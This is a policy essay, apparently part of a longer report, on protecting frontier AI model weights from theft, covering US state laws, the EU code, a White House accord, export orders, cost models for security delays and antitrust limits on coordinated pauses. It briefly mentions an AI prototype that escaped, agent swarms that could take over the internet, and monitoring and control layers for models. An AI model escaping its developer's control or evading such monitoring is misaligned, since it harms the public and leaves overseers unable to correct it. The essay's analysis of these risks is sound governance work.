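Developers must also follow their own frameworks, and California can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. A published promise to hold back a model until its weights were secure would therefore be enforceable. But a company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Had the law existed in May 2025, it would still have allowed Anthropic to shorten the list of attackers its security was meant to stop just before activating ASL-3.

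California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Under the definitions in AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), the theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model and used it quietly, the company might not have to report it.

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which required reasonable cybersecurity protections and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the bill into line with California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* shows that the final act uses California's wording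 on model weights.

New York gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. The state's Department of Financial Services also gained broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department has regulated financial companies' cybersecurity for almost a decade, so it may scrutinize developers more closely than the act requires.

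Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. From January 2028, an outside auditor must check each year whether a large developer has complied with the act and assess the developer's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the auditor gets unredacted versions of the published documents. An auditor could therefore read material like the six caveats that Anthropic removed from its August report.

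However, the auditor compares the company's conduct with the act and the company's own framework, not with RAND's levels. A company that promised little and kept its promises could therefore pass. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $3 million, for repeat violations. That is 0.6 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the audit rule covers.

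### The European code

The EU published its code in July 2025. The research centre CSET explains that signing is voluntary, but that following the code is one way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

The code's security rules appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks, including those from theft, are acceptable. If they are not, it must add protections and reassess the model, and where necessary keep it off the market or withdraw it. This security condition applies to training as well as release.

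The code lets the developer define the levels of risk, decide what is acceptable and choose which attackers its security should stop. Those attackers must include insiders and non-state attackers from outside, but the code covers states only as "other expected threat actors". A frontier developer could hardly claim that it doesn't expect states to attack. It could still argue that the remaining risk from them is acceptable, and the code sets no numerical limit for testing that argument.

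The developer must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the developer's security measures and how far they match guidance such as RAND's 2024 study. The Office receives it without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The Office also receives any outside security reviews that confidentiality rules allow the developer to share.

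But the report is due only when the model goes on the market, and sometimes up to 15 working days later. By then, the weights may have been exposed to theft for a long time. A developer that keeps a model for internal use, as Anthropic did with Model 2, might never have to report on it.

The AI Act gives the Commission stronger powers than the American states have. As adopted in 2024, it allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover from August 2026, and the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, which is 200 times the Illinois maximum. How well the AI Office can use these powers depends partly on its staff. The experts who led the drafting of the security chapter wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and wrote that existing employees constantly faced urgent deadlines.

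The code also has stricter reporting rules than California's law. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the theft of a leading model's weights would presumably count even if nobody was hurt. The code sensibly exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

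### The White House Accord and the Pentagon's rules

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and a committee of the company's board. The accord created no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

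*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They must have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord mostly concerns models that misbehave or help people do harm, and its four layers don't include protecting model weights from theft. An auditor might check for that protection anyway, because a company that can't control access to a model will struggle to control the model. But the company chooses the auditor, and the accord doesn't delay a model if the auditor finds a problem.

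Congress addressed theft more directly in the defence act it passed in December 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to write security rules for companies that supply it with AI. The strictest rules must give protection similar to that of the government's national security systems. They cover source code, training methods and weights, so they would protect some of the research ideas that the state laws leave out.

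Section 1513 set a June 2026 deadline for a progress report but no deadline for the rules. It also applies only to AI that the Pentagon acquires, so a developer could keep an unreleased model outside the rules or give up the contract. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the rules would reach suppliers through the Pentagon's existing procurement system, which gives officials a familiar way to enforce them.

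### The government's power to stop a release

The US government has already forced a developer to withdraw models, without a new law. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all non-Americans. DW reports that this included Anthropic's own non-American employees. Anthropic switched both models off. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies a 2018 export law as the most likely legal basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence.

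Anthropic said the government was worried about jailbreaks, not stolen weights. The department withdrew the order on 30 June after reviewing what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means goods reaching someone who was not supposed to have them. The government could plausibly use the same power against a developer with weak security. But that power would be a poor basis for a lasting rule, because the order was secret and there was no published standard for what Anthropic had to fix.

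*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the government now effectively licenses frontier models. An executive order signed on 2 June stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing, but two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The think tank accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and let companies challenge the decision in court.

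### Bills before Congress

Several proposals would replace these improvised arrangements. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Licensing would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient auditor. The FRONTIER Act would give oversight to civilian officials. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan said AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

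Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Weak security would rarely meet that test, because the government would have to prove that someone was about to steal the model and do something catastrophic with it, and competent spies leave little evidence of either. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

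### What intelligence agencies offer developers

The government has offered more help than it has demanded results. According to Legis1, section 6601 of the same defence act directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by states, including guidance on weaknesses in the supply chain. Under the White House's NSPM-11 memorandum, the government also offers help with vetting and research, and it has issued warnings such as September's advisory on distillation.

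The June executive order mainly helps everyone other than AI developers. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and a voluntary review of models 30 days before release. The review comes too late to protect a model's weights during training.

Companies may also hesitate to accept government help, because an agency can't advise on a weakness without learning about it. The Pentagon has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, when it labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A developer in that position has some reason to fear that officials would use its disclosures against it.

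### Why a developer may spend too little

The economic case for requiring security measures is that a developer pays the full cost of its security but suffers only part of the harm from a theft. If someone uses a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients bear most of the loss, which economists call an externality.

Let c be the cost of a security measure, Δp the amount by which it reduces the chance of theft, L the total harm from a theft and s the share of that harm that falls on the developer. The measure is worthwhile for society if

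Δp × L > c

but the developer gains from it only if

Δp × s × L > c

Suppose a security measure costs $300 million and reduces the chance of theft by five percentage points. Suppose also that a theft would do $20 billion of harm, a tenth of it to the developer. The expected benefit is $1 billion for society as a whole but only $100 million for the developer, so a company that considers only its own interests won't buy the measure.

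The government could instead make the developer pay for the harm after a theft. In this example, it would have to charge the remaining $18 billion. If only one theft in ten were discovered, the charge would have to be $180 billion to have the same effect. Few companies could pay that, which is a good reason to check security before a theft. Fines of $1 million are very small compared with either charge.

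The argument is weaker when the developer itself would lose a lot. A company whose main asset is its lead over rivals already has a strong reason to protect that lead, whatever the law requires. It has much less reason to pay for protection against harms to strangers, such as a terrorist using an old model that no longer earns much.

### Objections to compulsory rules

Rules can keep requiring security measures after they become outdated. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes SB 53 for only having a state agency report each year on how the law should change, instead of letting regulators set new standards themselves. The EU code handles this better, because a developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. But it is harder to check whether a developer has achieved an aim than whether it has adopted a listed measure. An inspector can see whether two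 people must approve access to the weights, but can't easily tell whether the whole system would stop an attack by a state.

Compulsory rules can also burden smaller firms, which have fewer people to do the paperwork. The American state laws therefore reserve their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the EU lets small firms give less detail. But a small company can still build a dangerous model, as California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53. In August, smaller developers also objected that they couldn't prepare for a federal framework that the White House had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but would not publish.

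The most serious objection is that strict rules would slow domestic developers while foreign ones carried on. Congress addressed this concern by requiring the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slower AI development when it writes its rules under section 1513. The European and New York rules apply to foreign companies that offer their models there, but not to a Chinese developer that stays out of those markets.

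The disclosure laws now in force are too weak to slow developers much, so this objection applies mainly to a future requirement such as SL4. Legislators could reduce the delay by passing the requirement several years before it takes effect. Developers would then have time to build the protection into new chips and data centres, and would have to stop work only if they missed the deadline.

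## Whether a leading developer should slow down to secure itself

Strict security slows a leading developer down, which can let its rivals catch up. Whether the developer should accept the delay depends on how likely a theft is, how far ahead the developer is and what it wants the lead for. Four proposals published since 2024 have shaped this debate. They differ on what a developer should do first, and only one includes slowing AI progress as a whole.

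### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had criticised the company's security, made the best-known case for secrecy in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 *Situational Awareness*. He thought developers might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, by about 2027. He argued that American companies, on their current course, would let China steal it.

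He wanted developers to protect their research secrets first. He thought a spy would gain far less from GPT-4's weights than from the methods companies were then inventing. Like RAND, he estimated that better methods made computing about three times as effective each year, so two years of stolen secrets would be worth roughly a tenfold increase in computing power. He thought a company could keep such secrets because only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough. Some trading firms keep their methods secret even though an employee could explain them in an hour.

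Aschenbrenner argued that protection of weights against state attackers could come later, but that work on it had to start immediately because it would take years to build. A developer that started late would have to choose between pressing ahead, which would let China steal the model, and waiting while its lead shrank. Aschenbrenner wanted to avoid that choice and was not asking for a slowdown. He accepted that security would slow research somewhat, but thought the United States would clearly be better off keeping 90 per cent of its speed as an advantage than losing the whole advantage to theft.

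Parts of the argument have held up poorly. Aschenbrenner predicted that the companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by mid-2026. No such leak is publicly known, though the lack of public reports is only weak evidence that none occurred. He also called Linwei Ding's theft from Google "probably just the tip of the iceberg", but a judge has since found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. His warning about lead times has held up much better, since OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly still at or just below SL3 in December 2026.

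*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply published in July 2024, argued that describing AI as a contest for national survival makes the dangerous race he feared more likely. I think this is a fair criticism of his language, which would do little to encourage China to agree to limits. It is a much weaker criticism of the security measures, because a developer also has to protect its models from criminals, whatever it believes about China.

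### Theft and sabotage between states

AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes what might happen if security falls behind. Its fictional American developer, OpenBrain, has security close to the real ratings. It reaches SL3 in mid-2026, with protection against states "barely on the horizon".

In the story, China is unsure when to steal a model from OpenBrain. OpenBrain will probably notice a theft and improve its defences, so China may get only one attempt. If it steals the current model, it gives up the chance of a better one, but if it waits, OpenBrain may become too hard to enter. It waits until February 2027, when the US government has only just asked for stronger security, and steals Agent-2, which triples the speed at which OpenBrain improves its methods.

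The thieves use an insider's login to get into about 25 servers. Each server sends out roughly 100 gigabytes, or 4 per cent of the model, slowly enough to avoid an obvious spike in traffic. The theft takes less than two hours. An outbound bandwidth limit of 100 gigabytes a day would have stretched it to about a month. RAND had recommended this defence in 2024, and the thieves succeed partly because OpenBrain lacks it.

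The scenario is a forecast written as a story, and it doesn't prove anything about what China will do. It implies that a developer needs to have protection against states ready before training a model that greatly speeds up AI research. The scenario's *Security Forecast* also rates the protection of weights separately from the protection of research secrets. In the story, Chinese spies steal the secrets for years before anyone steals the weights.

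After the theft, the United States tries to sabotage the Chinese project with cyberattacks. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to threaten such attacks well before a rival finishes building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

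The AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* summarises their reasoning. A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it and be able to threaten its rivals, or lose control and endanger everyone. Its rivals are worse off either way, so they have a reason to disrupt the project first. The three authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a lasting advantage.

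The strategy is written mainly for governments, so its advice to developers must partly be inferred. A company that accepted the strategy would first keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals, and would avoid anything that looked like a secret rush to build superintelligence.

This conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan. He wanted isolated data centres guarded like military bases, but a rival that can neither see into such a site nor steal from it has more reason to attack it, perhaps before the defences are finished. The strikes on data centres in the Gulf showed that such attacks are possible. Still, countries have tolerated a great deal of secret weapons research by their enemies, and a government would have to be very sure that an AI project was about to be decisive before it risked a war. The danger of sabotage is a good reason to tell rivals something about what a project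 is for, but it hardly justifies leaving weights unguarded, because weak security lets in many thieves besides the rival a government hopes to reassure.

### How long a delay is worth

A simple model can illustrate when a leading developer should stop and secure itself. Its numbers are invented, and it does not come from any of the four proposals.

Suppose a developer is L months ahead of its rivals. If it carries on as it is, there is a probability p that a theft wipes out the lead. If it first spends D months on security, the probability falls to q, but its rivals gain D months on it. Its expected lead is

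L × (1 − p) without the delay, and (L − D) × (1 − q) with it.

The delay preserves more of the lead if

D < L × (p − q) / (1 − q)

A developer with an eight-month lead might face a 60 per cent chance of theft now and a 20 per cent chance after a delay to improve security. The delay would then preserve more of its expected lead only if it lasted less than four months. Without a delay, the developer can expect to keep 3.2 months of its lead. A three-month delay raises this to 4 months, while a six-month delay cuts it to 1.6.

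The answer depends heavily on p. Nobody outside the companies knows whether a state that has broken in would have a 5 per cent or a 60 per cent chance of reaching the weights. At 5 per cent, even perfect security would justify a delay of only about 12 days. At 90 per cent, with q still at 20 per cent, better security could justify a delay of up to seven months. Aschenbrenner's comparison between keeping 90 per cent and keeping nothing assumes that theft is certain. In that case, the lead is worthless and almost any delay is an improvement.

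No values of p and q can justify a delay longer than the lead. Thiergart and the SL5 Task Force aimed to make SL5 possible in about three years, and few people think any developer is three years ahead. So a developer that cares about its lead should not pause all other work while it tries to reach SL5, though it might well stop for a few weeks or months to repair a particular weakness.

The limit moves when the assumptions change.

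| Change to the example | Longest delay that pays |
|---|---|
| No change | 4 months |
| Copying through the public service has already cut the lead to 4 months | 2 months |
| Thieves get two chances, and the new security works both times | 6 months |
| Thieves get two chances, and the new security works only the first time | 4 months |
| Security slows research by 10 per cent instead of stopping it | 40 months of slower research |
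| The developer needs a lead of at least 6 months for safety work | 2 months |

Distillation makes a delay less attractive because it shrinks the lead that better security would protect. If attackers are likely to try more than once, a delay becomes more attractive, but only if the new security keeps working. Over two attempts, the developer has a 16 per cent chance (0.4²) of keeping its lead without the new security and a 64 per cent chance (0.8²) with it. If attackers have caught up with the new security by the second attempt, the 64 per cent falls to 32 per cent and the longest worthwhile delay returns to four months.

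Doing security work alongside research makes the biggest difference. Two years at 90 per cent speed would shorten the developer's lead by 2.4 months. But the table's limit of 40 months is too high, because thieves can strike before the work is finished. The 10 per cent slowdown, which Aschenbrenner used as an example, may also be too low for protection against states. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that such protection would slow research a lot, including research on safety. If it halved the speed of research, the limit would fall to eight months.

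The last row of the table assumes a different goal. Aschenbrenner valued a lead partly because it might let a developer spend an extra six months on safety when AI began to improve itself. If a lead of less than six months is no use for this, the developer has a 40 per cent chance of getting the six months with no delay, an 80 per cent chance with a delay of up to two months, and no chance with a longer delay.

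Someone who mainly fears that a terrorist will get hold of the model cares less about the lead. For them, security reduces expected harm by (p − q) times the damage the thief could do, and a delay of more than four months may be worthwhile. The benefit shrinks once a rival with worse security has an equally dangerous model, because the thief can then steal that one.

### Delaying training, internal use or release

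A developer can slow down selectively, by delaying a model's release, its use inside the company or its training. These delays differ greatly in how much they hold the developer back and in what they protect.

Delaying release costs revenue but need not slow research. It prevents misuse by customers and copying through the public service. In the case of Mythos Preview, it also gave other organisations some time to use the model for repairs, but not enough. Delay protects much less against theft because the weights already exist, although the developer can keep them on fewer machines.

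To delay internal use, a developer can train the model, encrypt the weights and store them offline until its defences are ready. OpenAI did something similar in July when it locked away its escaped prototype. Aschenbrenner worried that developers would be under great pressure to run automated researchers on the computers that run finished models, yet would protect those computers less well than the ones used for training. Storing the model avoids this risk. However, the developer loses more progress by waiting as models get better at research. If it stored a model like Agent-2, it would give up two months of progress, at its old speed, for every month it waited.

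Delaying training is the only one of these measures that leaves no weights to steal, and it may be necessary when training itself is dangerous, as it was before the break-in at Hugging Face. But it usually sets a developer back the most. If training takes four months, a developer that trains a model while building its defences can use the model up to four months sooner than one that finishes its defences first. Delaying training also doesn't protect ideas that researchers already know.

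A developer worried about theft should usually delay release first and internal use next. It should delay training only if it can't protect the weights during training or can't contain the model.

### Rivals who keep going

The formula assumes that rivals continue at full speed while the leader waits. Many people think this alone settles the matter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that the race can't slow down, and calls Anthropic's idea of a verified pause "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market now depends on AI. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months. Tens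 of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused.

Part of the reply is that some rivals advance partly by copying the leader's models and ideas. If half of a rival's progress comes from copying, it will gain only about half a month for each month the leader waits, and the limit in the example doubles to eight months. How much of China's progress comes from copying is disputed, and this reply doesn't hold for a rival whose own research is strong.

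The objection is stronger when applied to competition between American companies. If a Chinese agency steals Anthropic's weights, Anthropic loses its lead over Chinese developers but not over OpenAI. If Anthropic delays its research to prevent the theft, it loses ground to both. A company that thinks mostly about its domestic competitors will therefore delay too little, even when a delay would be good for the country. Aschenbrenner called this a tragedy of the commons, and it is a good argument for imposing the same security rules on every leading American developer.

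An agreement is attractive because, if all the rivals waited too, the leader would lose nothing by waiting and the limit would disappear.

### Anthropic's proposal for coordinated pacing

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, said the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic acknowledged that it would be hard to check whether companies had complied, since a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

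Support for slowing AI grew quickly over the summer. "Pacing the Frontier", a July statement by employees of leading developers asking for a way to slow AI, gathered more than 1,200 signatures. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

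In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He no longer thought investing in preventing harm was enough, and wanted capabilities to advance more slowly so that prevention could keep up. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that Amodei's main concern, rather than theft, was that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

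Dario Amodei wanted developers to start by giving outside evaluators access. Anthropic promised independent evaluators the same access as employees, with desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Amodei also wanted democratic countries to agree on safety standards and then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

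No company will trust a rival's promise to wait unless someone can check it. Evaluators could start to do that checking between American companies, and letting them in doesn't slow anyone down. This does not yet address developers in China.

### The antitrust difficulty

AI companies that agree to slow down risk breaking competition law. Felstead (2026) explains why in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the good and bad effects of most such agreements, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. A promise by several AI developers to stop building and releasing models looks a lot like an agreement to limit production.

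Good intentions might not protect developers from antitrust liability. When an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety, the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the possible harm is so large and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn of years in court and damages of three times the loss.

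The antitrust risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. A company that decides by itself to wait has made no agreement, so it faces little risk. If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement between the companies but still risky. The commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause work are also evidence that the companies agreed to restrict output.

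In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, over an alleged agreement to slow down. The suit claims that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. The case looks thin, because executives who publicly praise the same essay have not obviously agreed to anything, but it could still discourage them from holding the talks.

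Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver to let competitors discuss safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and think the companies can hold safety talks without an exemption. A US waiver also wouldn't cover Europe, where the EU stopped granting individual exemptions of this kind in 2004.

Felstead would prefer guidance from the antitrust agencies or, better still, a law that requires developers to stop when their models cross stated thresholds. A company that stops because the law requires it isn't conspiring with its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also turns to Congress and proposes principles for legislation.

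Antitrust law is mostly an obstacle to a general slowdown. A developer can adopt a security condition for its own models without consulting anyone, and Congress can impose one on all developers. So companies can't reasonably use antitrust law as an excuse for protecting their own model weights poorly.

### Better models as a defence

Better models also help defenders, so some people oppose any delay. But Anthropic says Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in its first weeks, faster than people could repair them. A better model would mostly lengthen the list of unrepaired flaws unless it also helped people write, test and install the repairs.

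The argument is stronger for the developer's own systems. A company can use its best model to search its own code, and its engineers can install the fixes the same day. But the security team needs only a few well-guarded copies of the model for this work, and the company can do it without selling the model or starting to train the next one.

### Secrecy and the concentration of power

Under Aschenbrenner's plan, researchers would work in sealed rooms under constant surveillance and have less freedom to leave the company. A few executives and officials would then know what the most powerful AI could do, and almost nobody else could check their claims about it.

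Critics see the calls for a slowdown in much the same way. Berkowitz reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate economic and technological power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to go public. He doubts that the industry should police itself. A leading developer benefits if everyone slows down while it is ahead, so outsiders have good reason to ask who sets the pace.

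This objection is strong against secrecy about what models can do and how they behave, but security doesn't require that kind of secrecy. A developer has to hide its weights and the details of its methods. It can still publish test results, incidents and the rules it follows, and let evaluators use a model without being able to copy it. Each evaluator adds some risk of a leak or theft, but that risk seems justified, because otherwise the public would have to take the developer's word for whether it was secure.

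### Open models that close the gap

Guarding a model may seem pointless if anyone can soon download one nearly as good. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models with open weights. Quartz (2026) reports that one of these models, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came close to the best American models at a lower cost.

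Open models weaken the case for a long delay. If the best of them is two months behind, the lead in the example falls from eight months to two, and the longest worthwhile delay falls from four months to one. Protection is still worthwhile, because a thief gains whatever the closed model can do that the open ones can't. That gap may be largest for unreleased models, which a state would most want to steal.

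In July, 235 companies defended open models in a letter organised by Microsoft. They argued that closed models are not automatically safe because "they can be breached, misused" (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). That is correct, but it supports better security at closed developers at least as strongly as it supports open models. Amodei denied wanting to ban open models. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that he called instead for compulsory safety tests and tighter controls on chips and distillation.

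### When to stop waiting

A developer that promises to wait "until secure" could wait forever. Attackers keep improving, and RAND's experts couldn't agree on whether any defence would seriously hinder a leading state. The developer therefore needs a way to decide when further waiting is not worthwhile.

The model suggests one. Suppose the developer has R months of its lead left and the chance of theft is now q. Another month of security work is worthwhile only if it lowers that chance by more than

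(1 − q) / (R − 1)

If a developer has six months of its lead left and a 40 per cent chance of theft, another month of security work is worthwhile only if it cuts that chance by more than 12 percentage points. With three months left and the same chance of theft, the cut has to be more than 30 points. The easiest repairs usually come first, so each month's work tends to reduce the risk by less, even as the reduction needed to justify further delay grows. The delay therefore ends fairly soon.

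Nobody can measure the chance of theft this precisely, so the developer would have to name the protections it is waiting for and the longest it will wait, and let someone outside the company judge whether it has finished. A deadline alone would tempt it to wait without improving its security, and OpenAI's escape in September showed the danger of letting a company judge its own repairs. If the deadline arrives before the protections are ready, the developer could resume training but keep the finished weights in storage. It would then fall less far behind its rivals, and thieves would have far fewer copies to target.
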